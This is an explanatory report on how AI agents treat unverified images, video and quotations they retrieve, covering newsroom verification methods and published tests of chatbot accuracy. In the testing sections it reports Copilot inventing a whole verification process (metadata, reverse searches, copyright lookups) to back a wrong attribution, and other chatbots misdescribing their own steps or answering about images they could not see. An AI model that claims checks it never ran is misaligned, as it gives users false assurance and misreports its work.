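# How AI agents should treat unverified media they retrieve and pass on

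## What it means for an agent to pass on unverified media

An AI agent is an AI model that takes steps by itself, such as running searches, opening pages, reading files and writing up what it finds. When people ask agents about current events or have them compile briefings, the agents come across photographs, video clips, recordings and quotations. Often nobody has established where these came from. They may be genuine, but the evidence to show it is missing. An agent passes such material on by repeating it to a user, handing it to another agent or saving it in a file that someone will read later.

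An *item* here is one image, video, recording or quotation that an agent has retrieved. An item is *authentic* if the person credited with it made it at the time and place claimed, and nobody has since altered it in a way that changes its meaning. Its *provenance* is its history, from its maker to the page where the agent found it. *Verification* means gathering evidence about provenance and content until the evidence meets a stated standard. *Verifying Online Information*, a First Draft handbook for newsrooms, organises this work around five checks (provenance, source, date, location and motivation) and warns that they will not always give a definite answer.

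### From question to answer

The following example is invented, and later sections will return to it. On the morning after a flood in the town of Eastmere, a user asks an agent for a one-page briefing on what happened overnight. The agent finds three items that nobody has checked: an uncredited photo of a flooded hospital entrance, a 20-second clip whose uploader says the speaker is the mayor, and the quotation "We were told the wall would hold", which appears on three websites.

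The agent's model finished training before the flood, so the agent has to look the flood up. This is generally called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents for the question and gives their text to the model, which answers from them instead of from its training alone. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes AI search in much the same way, as retrieval followed by an answer "grounded" in what was retrieved. Grounding only ties the answer to the retrieved text, so if a retrieved caption is wrong, an answer that follows it faithfully is wrong too.

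An agent goes beyond one round of RAG because it also chooses what to fetch next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, built an image-checking agent whose loop shows the pattern. At each turn the model writes a short piece of reasoning (r) and picks one tool action (a), such as a web search, a reverse image search or a closer look at part of the picture. The tool returns an observation (o). All of this goes into a running history, so before turn t the model works from

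H_t = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

After at most 24 actions, the model writes its report from the original image and the whole history, citing the observations that support its verdict. A general research agent can run the same kind of loop without having to cite its observations. Its history can then include a caption copied from a web page alongside the agent's own conclusions, with nothing in the format to mark which of them anyone has checked.

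Items can enter that history at several points. The user may attach one to the question. Search results contain thumbnails and snippets, and a quotation in a snippet may appear without its surrounding paragraph. An opened page contains captioned pictures and attributed quotations, and another agent's notes can contain all of these secondhand. Sometimes the agent gets only a description of the item. For example, a text-only agent will receive the caption of the hospital photo but not the photo. In EviScene, a separate model request extracts the relevant passages from each web page, so the model that writes the report need not see the whole page.

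### How an item can mislead

First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* sorts misleading content into seven types, from satire to outright fabrication, and Wang and colleagues count twelve kinds of factual error in images. An agent with a retrieved item in hand can manage with fewer. Most cases fall under one of these five:

- **Wholly fabricated.** Nobody photographed the scene or spoke the words. In November 2025, as Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* records, fake images of a train attack at Huntingdon in England circulated, and both the chatbot Grok and Google Lens' AI overviews told users that they showed the attack. Quotations can start as jokes. The French satirical site Le Gorafi "reported" that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands, partisan Facebook pages rebuilt the story around real factory footage, and a worker then challenged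 Macron to shake his hand.
- **Altered.** Someone changed a genuine item so that its meaning changed. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone added a paragraph about threats to another school to a *Miami Herald* story and circulated the screenshot on Snapchat.
- **Real but wrongly captioned.** The picture is genuine and the account of it is false. A photo of Syrian refugees on Lesbos in 2015 did the rounds in 2018 as a picture of the migrant "caravan" heading for the United States.
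- **Real but misattributed.** The item exists, but the credit goes to the wrong maker or speaker. A video about Kenya's 2017 election spread on WhatsApp under BBC branding until the BBC said that the video was not its own. With quotations, this means real words in the wrong mouth.
- **Accurate but impossible to trace.** First Draft's handbook imagines an eyewitness in Cairo who films something and sends it to a friend in Paris, who posts it. If the friend leaves out the eyewitness's name and strangers re-upload copies, the video is still true, but nobody further along can show that it is. Such an item misleads only when someone presents it as established.

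The Eastmere photo could belong to any of the five, or to none.

The list leaves out pictures that give a slanted version of the truth. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, studied image posts on X in seven languages that other users had flagged as misleading, and found that such pictures were among the most common types. A photo of one flooded doorway can be real and correctly captioned and still lead a reader to believe that the whole hospital was under water. People and machines also wrongly reject things that are real. Full Fact found that in September 2025 Grok wrongly dated a police video of that year's "Unite the Kingdom" rally to 2020.

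Sources differ on which kind is most common. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked images, found that the most common type was a picture, often unmodified, paired with a false claim about what it shows. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for visual misinformation in 2026, citing a count across 49 fact-checking organisations by the verification service ImageWhisperer. But ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 3,876 claims up to late July, lists full AI generation as the top method. The two statements may be compatible, since the report counts text claims as well as pictures. The report also classifies 2,647 of the claims, about two thirds, as non-AI, so an agent that looks only for AI fakes would miss much of the misinformation.

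### "Is it AI-generated?" and "does it show what is claimed?"

Several tools address the first question. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in AI-generated media that a matching tool can detect. *Content credentials* are signed data attached to a file that record how someone made and edited it, under a standard called C2PA. Both provide evidence about how the file was made. They don't establish whether the picture shows Eastmere hospital last night, because either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second.

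Even a perfect AI detector would miss a genuine photograph with a false caption because, as Jaidka and colleagues point out, the image contains no manipulation to find. Conversely, a synthetic picture can show a situation that reference material confirms. Wang and colleagues' test collection of 10,174 images includes 2,073 such pictures, which it labels "supported" because the label concerns the depicted situation, not how the picture was made. Footage can also be neither AI-generated nor genuine. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes a video that appeared to show a military strike during a 2020 India–Pakistan border conflict but came from the video game Arma 2. Someone who asked only whether AI had made the clip would have been correctly told "no", without learning that the strike wasn't real.

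Professional fact-checkers often establish that an item is false without settling whether AI made it. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 Full Fact articles that raised the possibility of AI involvement. Full Fact was unequivocal about AI involvement in 33 articles and said "almost certainly", or something close to it, in another 13. In the other 66, it used weaker language or did not assess the likelihood. It still found all 112 items false in some way.

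Answering the second question usually requires evidence from outside the picture. When Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 search tools, its accuracy (averaged over true and false images) rose only from 76% to 78%, but the share of cases in which it both reached the right verdict and gave sufficient grounds rose from under 4% to about 50%. The share without search was low partly because a model with nothing to consult has little to cite. Still, a user deciding whether to rely on a picture needs those grounds.

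The first question still matters. Suppose the hospital entrance really did flood, but the image of it is AI-generated. The image could count as "supported" in Wang and colleagues' sense, but it would not be authentic and would be no evidence of the flood. A user who took it for a photograph would be wrong about what they were looking at, even if what they believed about the hospital was true. A picture offered as a record of an event has to be both authentic and supported.

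### Stating, attributing and endorsing

The agent also has to choose what to do with the item in a sentence. To *state* something is to make the claim oneself. *Attribution* means saying who makes the claim. *Endorsement* means presenting retrieved material as something the user can rely on. Here is one sentence in each form:

| Form | Sentence | What the agent vouches for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating | Floodwater reached the entrance of Eastmere hospital last night. | The water reached the entrance. |
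| Attributing | According to the caption on an uncredited photo, floodwater reached the entrance of Eastmere hospital last night. | The caption exists and reads this way. |
| Endorsing | As this photo confirms, floodwater reached the entrance of Eastmere hospital last night. | The water reached the entrance, and the photo is good evidence of it. |

An agent can endorse media without using a word like "confirms". If it puts the photo in the briefing under the heading "Damage" without comment, it has endorsed the photo, because the user will reasonably assume that the photo shows the damage in question.

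When an agent attributes a statement to someone, it claims that the person said it, and that claim can be false. An agent that writes "The mayor said the town was safe" doesn't vouch for the town's safety, but it does vouch for the speaker being the mayor, which nobody has checked in the Eastmere clip. A careful agent attributes the statement only as far back as it can see, in this case to whoever posted the clip. *Corroboration* is support from a source that did not get the claim from the first source. If three websites carry the same quotation, the agent can't tell from the number of pages whether they got it independently.

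A *caveat* states what is unknown or unchecked about an item, and an agent can err by leaving one out or by adding one. It makes a *false endorsement* when it presents a false or misattributed item as reliable. It adds a *needless caveat* when it warns about an item that the available evidence was enough to confirm. An agent that doubted everything would avoid every false endorsement, but its briefings would be useless to someone deciding whether to drive to a particular hospital. The goal is *calibration*, a match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true.

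### What a reporter has that an agent lacks

Newsrooms have faced the same problem for years, and much of their practice carries over to agents, though some of it depends on a reporter being able to ask people. After a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa, Japan, Reuters checked an online video of a mudslide. US Geological Survey records confirmed the earthquake. The team then spoke to the person who had filmed the video and obtained the original file, whose metadata (the details a device stores about time, place and equipment) gave coordinates. Staff compared the buildings, trees, fencing and hills in the video with Google Street View, and satellite imagery taken the next day showed the mudslide at those coordinates.

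An agent can look up the earthquake, and with the right tools it may be able to do the Street View comparison. But the coordinates came from the original file, which was obtained through a conversation. Without that conversation, the agent has to work out the location from the picture, which is harder and more error-prone. First Draft's handbook advises journalists to pick up the phone, and says that even a direct message can reveal far more than they would otherwise learn. An agent with a messaging tool could write to whoever posted the hospital photo, but a user who wants the briefing in five minutes will not wait for the reply.

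Scale is another difference. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. When a newspaper prints a wrongly captioned photo, the mistake is public, so a rival or a reader can catch it. An assistant can repeat the same caption in thousands of private conversations, and no outsider sees more than one or two of them.

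Few of those users will check the sources behind the answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Shi and colleagues found that people visited an outside website alongside 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since some ChatGPT sessions don't use the web at all.

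People say they click through to sources more often than browsing records suggest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, but most respondents do not use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the figure is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. People who seek out news from a chatbot may well be more curious than the average Google user, and the Reuters Institute warns that such answers can overstate what people do. The browsing records are a better guide to behaviour, though they cover search in general rather than news in particular.

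For Eastmere, this means a doubt about the photo has to appear in the briefing itself. If the only sign of trouble is a missing credit on the linked page, most users will never see it.

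## How often AI assistants misreport images and news they look up

In published tests, AI assistants gave wrong answers between about 4% and about 95% of the time, mostly because the tasks differed. Answering a multiple-choice question with five options about a figure in that morning's BBC report is fairly easy, while naming the photographer of an uncaptioned press photo is very hard. Some testers ask only about rumours they already know to be false. An error rate therefore means little unless the task is known, and nobody has measured one that applies to everything an agent might look up.

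### Rumours that are still spreading

The test closest to the Eastmere briefing is a trial that Full Fact published in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask about claims they were checking. They put the questions to several chatbots just before each fact check went online, and again afterwards. In the first round, the chatbots could not yet draw on Full Fact's answer, and an agent similarly has no fact check to use on the morning after a flood. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

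In the first five months they logged 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One entry can cover several models. For example, four models took an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission for a real one, and that counts once. Full Fact gives no total of questions asked, so the trial yields no error rate, but its list is long enough to sort. The 33 errors from before publication divide like this:

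| Type of error | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False taken as real | 16 | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window real. |
| Wrong event | 10 | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro said a video of a gas explosion in Russia showed a fire in Belfast. |
| Real taken as fake | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the UAE AI-generated. |
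| False statement about a document or a person | 6 | Grok said Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. |

Most of the fakes in the top row came from AI generators, but ChatGPT also mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences and a scene from an Egyptian television series for a real battlefield accident.

In the wrong-event cases, a chatbot sometimes rejected the false rumour about an image but linked the image to another wrong event. A picture of a traffic jam in Armenia was circulating with the claim that it showed people fleeing fuel shortages in Crimea. Grok repeated that claim, while Gemini 2.5 Pro said the picture showed the 2023 Burning Man festival in Nevada. When the reporters asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT said that it matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named the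 street in Tel Aviv. Few readers would doubt an answer that specific, because it looks like the result of a check.

Only one entry concerns real material mistaken for fake. That is weak evidence that the error is rare, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false.

Publishing the fact check helped, though not reliably. Every model that had got the Ryanair picture wrong corrected itself afterwards. On the Artemis image, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to reach the right answer, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

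### What Google and OpenAI objected to

Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that most people never use. The objection is partly fair because two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the newest generation at the time, and it appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries and two of the six later ones. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but by then Full Fact's articles on those claims were online. The retest suggests that Gemini can find a published fact check, but it doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before the articles were published.

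OpenAI also objected to the use of developer access (an application programming interface, or API) because it differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use. This difference is a serious problem for estimating how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but it matters less for agents, which developers commonly build on APIs.

OpenAI's other point, the strongest of those raised, is that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that receives a link may never load the picture, and then it can only guess from whatever text it gets. Some of the answers look like guesses. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". The trial is therefore poor evidence of how well these models read images. It is better evidence of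 what they do when they can't see one, which matters because agents often receive links without the files. The models should have said that they couldn't see the image.

X, whose chatbot Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, did not reply.

### Real photographs, and checks that nobody ran

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (CJR, 2025) describes an August 2025 test of how well chatbots identify photos when given the photos themselves. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ten photos to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The photos were genuine, widely published and taken by photojournalists from prominent agencies. The researchers asked whether each photo was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. A human fact-checker could have found the answers fairly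 quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If the researchers divided the queries evenly, 40 to a chatbot, GPT-5 gave at least ten of the 14 correct answers and the other six chatbots gave at most four between them. The standard was strict, since an answer with the right town and day but the wrong photographer failed. The chatbots did best on places, worse on dates and worst on photographers, so someone who only wants to know whether a photo shows last night's flood could have got a useful answer more than 5% of the time. Many of the errors arose because most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description.

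Every chatbot called at least one of the ten photos AI-generated, and the worst, o4-mini-high, did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza because it had found no copy at a reputable outlet or agency, where it reasoned such a striking scene would surely have appeared. The picture had in fact appeared, but the reasoning would be bad even if the search had been sound. If a nurse took the Eastmere hospital photo at four in the morning, no agency will have it a few hours later, and an agent that reasons like GPT-5 will tell the user that a real photo is fake. A chatbot might also call a downloaded copy of a photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the other way round.

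When the researchers gave Copilot a screenshot of a picture taken during an earthquake in Myanmar, it misidentified the picture and made up an entire investigation to support its answer. It said it had extracted the camera's metadata, although the screenshot contained none. It also said it had run the picture through three reverse image search engines, worked out the sun's position with a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat, and looked up the credit in US Copyright Office records. It concluded that all of this confirmed that someone named John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

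Claiming a check that never happened does more damage than an ordinary mistake because it removes the reader's reason to look further. A user who is told only "this is Moscow" may still wonder how the chatbot knows. The Tow Center found chatbots misdescribing their own steps on several occasions but did not count how often this happened. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, found a related fault when they tested chatbots on clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora. Grok detected the Sora watermark on one clip but credited the clip to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist. With the watermarks removed, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify the clips as AI-made in 78% to 95% of tests. None of them mentioned in more than 13% of tests that it had no means of detecting AI-made video.

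*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) provides the best sign that outright invention has become unusual. The study ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 image questions each, with search tools, and recorded every step. An AI judge then checked for six kinds of hidden fault. It flagged few cases of invented provenance, meaning web addresses, dates or source names that no tool had returned. In three of the four models, the main faults were citing a page that did not support the claim and relying on a page over what the picture plainly showed. A second judge, from another company's model family, reviewed a sample and agreed on the unsupportive citations in only 75% of cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that can run a search should be less likely to make one up but can still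 misread the results.

### Written news and its sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), is the largest test of this kind, but it is now mostly out of date. The EBU and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers date from 24 May to 10 June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers did not try to trick the assistants.

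The headline percentages rest on the 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one serious enough to affect the answer materially. Sourcing was the most frequent culprit, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. (Among answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations.)

The 45% includes answers that were correct but had a useless link, because the study counts that as a sourcing problem. It therefore does not show that nearly half of the answers were false, though people often quote it that way. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The rate for all four assistants was 31%, and it falls to about 18% without Gemini. Some problems were more serious than a useless link. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as reporting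 by Radio France.

The broadcasters had a stake in the result, because they were judging how AI companies treat the broadcasters' work and they want concessions from those companies. But they hid the assistants' names from the raters. They also reported that, among answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. That comparison is rough, since the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round, and the later questions were less likely to concern developing stories. No newer round seems to exist. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

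More recent models do far better on a narrower task. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, and GPT-5 85.0%. Scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots had to answer without the five options. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with roughly 90% in the other languages.

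Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that 39% of the errors occurred because the chatbots found nothing relevant. Another 33% occurred because they answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. The second kind of error is the text version of the wrong-event error. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always read it correctly.

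The models did much worse when a question contained a false detail. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues also added one false detail to each question from the US and Canada set. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Spotting the false detail was not always enough, as Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right answer only 55% of the time. A user who asks "When did the wall behind Eastmere hospital give way?" may be repeating a rumour, and an assistant that searches for the time has already assumed that the wall collapsed.

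All of these questions were based on published BBC journalism, a highly reliable source, so the study shows that assistants can repeat a reliable report once they have found it. It doesn't test whether they can recognize an unreliable source.

Error rates appear higher on contested subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer with one wrong date counts the same in that figure as one that is entirely wrong.

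### Repeating known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has audited chatbots since 2024. It takes ten false claims spreading online and asks each chatbot about every claim in three ways. As Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains, one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written as if by someone who wants help spreading it. Testing 11 chatbots this way produces 330 answers.

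In January 2026, 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, repeated the false claims NewsGuard tested more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is the latest overall rate NewsGuard has announced; it audited the same chatbots again in May 2026 but didn't announce one.

NewsGuard's 28% figure reflects how well chatbots resist repeating falsehoods, not how often their answers about the news are false. The audit asks only about ten false claims, and a third of its prompts come from someone who wants the falsehood repeated. It can show when one chatbot gives in far more easily than its rivals. But a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, so the audit cannot detect when a chatbot rejects something real, as every chatbot did with the Tow Center's photos.

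Ten claims is also a very small sample. In June 2025, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40%, made up of 28.5% false answers and 11.5% refusals. A month later the rate was 25%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). July's rumours were probably easier, since eleven chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in four weeks.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses repeating a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The EBU points out that the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. Among the prompts they answered, the share with a falsehood rose from about 26% to 35%. The chatbots' answers did get worse, but a good part of the near-doubling came from chatbots no longer declining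 to answer.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, which the audits don't do, and leaves out the propagandist's prompts. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the search engines, which NPR counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. This comparison is more useful than any error rate on its own to someone choosing between a chatbot and a page of links. Google correctly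 objected that such queries are rare in normal use, but that matters little to a user who has just come across one of these stories.

Some answers combined a false claim with an accurate caveat. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the opening would have seen only a false claim attributed to a respectable magazine.

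### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tow Center's photo test on the models of late 2026, and the 5% figure is not a fair measure of them. GPT-5 already did far better than the other models in August 2025, partly because it seemed to sometimes run real reverse image searches. Wu and colleagues found that adding such a search tool raised accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points in three of the four models they tested.

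The most relevant tests from 2026 still show much room for improvement. In April, *MERRIN* (2026) gave search agents questions whose answers lay in web pages, images, video and audio, mixed with conflicting and incomplete material. Agents built on ten different models averaged 22.3% accuracy, and the best set-up reached 40.1%, below the human participants. In September, *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 identified the source of the falsehood in misleading image-and-text pairs 71.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model. The two-point gap may mean that better models alone will be slow to fix the problem, but a comparison between two companies' models is weak evidence of a trend.

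## Tracing an image or video to its origin

Fact-checkers trace pictures in a fairly fixed order, and an agent with search tools can follow most of it. GIJN's *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*, a checklist for journalists and aid workers, tells them to first assume that an item is inaccurate, or that someone has copied it from elsewhere and put it in a new context. An agent shouldn't report this working assumption as a finding.

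### Did the event happen?

First Draft advises asking whether an item is connected to a real event before looking into who made it. For example, if a video shows long queues and unhappy passengers at Chicago's O'Hare airport but nobody is reporting problems there that day, there is little point in working out who filmed it.

The check is harder in breaking news, when the event itself may be what the user is asking about. For Eastmere, the agent can look for river levels, flood warnings and road closures. Suppose it finds an official flood warning from 11 p.m. and a council notice listing closed roads. The flood happened, but neither document mentions the hospital or would show that the photo came from Eastmere. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a paper on image rumours, likewise notes that a news report on the same topic as a flood photo doesn't establish where or when the photo was taken.

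### First Draft's five questions

First Draft then asks about provenance, source, date, location and motivation. For each question it gives five possible answers, ranked from "no" to "yes". This table condenses the version for photos:

| Question | Weak or missing answer | Partial answer | Strong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance: is this the original? | The same photo was online before the event, or similar photos suggest a composite. | It is the earliest of many copies, but the uploader hasn't confirmed it. | The source sent it directly and has spoken to the newsroom. |
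| Source: who took it? | It came from an anonymous number, or from a username found nowhere else. | Searches on the name, profile photo or website identify the uploader. | The photographer's answers fit the file's metadata, the weather and their other posts. |
| Date: when? | Only the upload time is known, or not even that. | The upload came soon after the event, and details match other eyewitness reports. | Metadata and other checks agree on the time. |
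| Location: where? | There are no location data and no visual clues. | Signs, buildings or clothing suggest a region. | Landmarks match a map at exact coordinates, and the photographer can describe others nearby. |
| Motivation: why? | Nobody knows who took it. | The uploader has ties to a campaign group, but their reason for taking this photo is unclear. | The photographer explains the circumstances. |

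The video version is similar, except that for the date, First Draft ranks matching weather and shadows highest, above a conversation with the person who filmed the video.

Provenance comes first because the other answers depend on it. If the agent is looking at a copy, the username, upload time and location tag all belong to the copy. Finding the same photo online from before the event counts as the weakest answer in the table, but it is the most useful result an agent can get, since it proves that the photo doesn't show the event. GIJN's checklist also recommends looking for the largest version, which is usually the original, although software that enlarges pictures has made this clue less reliable. Suppose the agent first finds a small version of the Eastmere photo on a news aggregator, then finds a much larger copy in a public community group, posted at 5:40 a.m. The larger copy is a better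 candidate for the original, but the person who posted it may have received it from someone else.

To answer the source question, the agent has to distinguish the person who posted the photo from the person who took it. It can read the account's other posts, look for the same username on other networks and consider whether the account holder was plausibly nearby. In the Eastmere example, the username appears nowhere else, which puts the source close to the bottom of First Draft's scale. An agent with a messaging tool could use a test from GIJN's checklist by asking the uploader for pictures taken just before and after this one. Someone who only copied the photo won't have any, though they could now make some with an image generator.

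An upload time shows only that the photo is no newer than the post, and it can mislead an agent about the hour. First Draft noted in its 2020 guide that Facebook and Twitter showed Pacific time to anyone who wasn't logged in, and agents often browse logged out. If Eastmere is eight hours ahead of Pacific time, a site that still does this will show the 5:40 a.m. post as 9:40 the previous evening. That is before the flood warning, so an agent that missed the time zone would conclude that the photo was old.

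Metadata would help, but almost all social networks strip it from uploaded pictures, and a camera's clock may still be on its factory setting. First Draft thought only the most sophisticated fraudsters would fake metadata, which looks optimistic because free software can rewrite it in seconds. Weather and shadows are harder to fake in a real photo. The heavy rain in the Eastmere photo fits the records for that night, but it would also fit an earlier flood at the same hospital, so it is worth searching local news for earlier floods there.

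Location is often the question an agent can answer best alone. Users can set a location tag to anything, so the tag isn't enough. First Draft recommends combining several visible features, such as a billboard's telephone area code, a mast on a hill and an oddly shaped roof. Satellite pictures may be out of date after a flood or a war. Suppose the canopy, the ramp and half of a sign in the Eastmere photo all match street-level pictures of the hospital's east entrance. That is strong evidence of the location and rules out a hospital in another town, but the photo could still show an old flood or be an AI edit of an ordinary picture of that entrance.

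First Draft concedes that motivation is nearly impossible to verify, so an agent should use it only as background. Someone campaigning for a new flood wall has a reason to post an old flood picture as if it were recent, but campaigners also photograph current floods.

### The Associated Press rule

Staff at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, check an item's source and content separately, and the item must pass both checks. Fergus Bell, who developed the process, explained it in an interview with Poynter (2012), a journalism institute. To confirm the source, staff find the person who made the item and get permission to use it. To confirm the content, they establish what the item shows without taking that person's word for it. If AP could confirm the content but couldn't find the source, it didn't send the item out, however compelling the item was.

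Checking the source separately from the location matters because the two checks catch different mistakes. An honest eyewitness can name the wrong street, and the person who posted a correctly located picture may have altered it. If an agent takes the location from the uploader's caption and then trusts the uploader because the location makes sense, which is an easy mistake to make, it has used the caption as evidence for both.

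AP also had a wider group look at each item before release. Silverman's *Creating a Verification Workflow* describes a video that supposedly showed a helicopter going down in Ukraine. Bell recognised it during this review, and it turned out to be an edited version of a video from Syria.

These accounts are old, but AP still does this kind of work. It launched a set of checking tools called AP Verify in December 2025, and its journalists used them to authenticate footage of a Texas flood, according to NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025).

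Agents will rarely pass the source check because they rarely speak to anyone, so following AP's rule to the letter would mean dropping nearly every eyewitness picture. That seems too strict for agents, since they can tell their users that a photo is unverified, whereas AP supplies pictures that other newsrooms publish as fact. An agent still shouldn't call an item verified when only one of the two checks has succeeded. The Eastmere photo does fairly well on the content check but fails the source check, so AP would have held it back.

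### Searching with the picture or with a description

A reverse image search uses a picture as the query. As CJR explains, tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn the picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for matching fingerprints in a database. The tool doesn't need to recognise what the picture shows. Coverage varies between search engines, so a second one can be worth trying. In 2020 First Draft found that TinEye could sort results by date but had a much smaller database than Google, and that the Russian search engine Yandex could find mirrored copies.

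Most chatbots in the Tow Center's photo test searched using their own descriptions of the photos. One photo showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity used a Spanish-style number plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water to find the right city, day and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photos it got entirely right. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then chose Italy because the other clues were European. An ordinary reverse image search finds news articles that ran this exact photo, many with the photographer's name.

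Grok made an error of judgement that a better model might avoid, but another test photo shows a problem that better judgement can't fix. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a photo of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Both photos fit the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". Short descriptions like this one, or "flooded hospital entrance at night", fit many places because they leave out most of the detail that distinguishes one from another.

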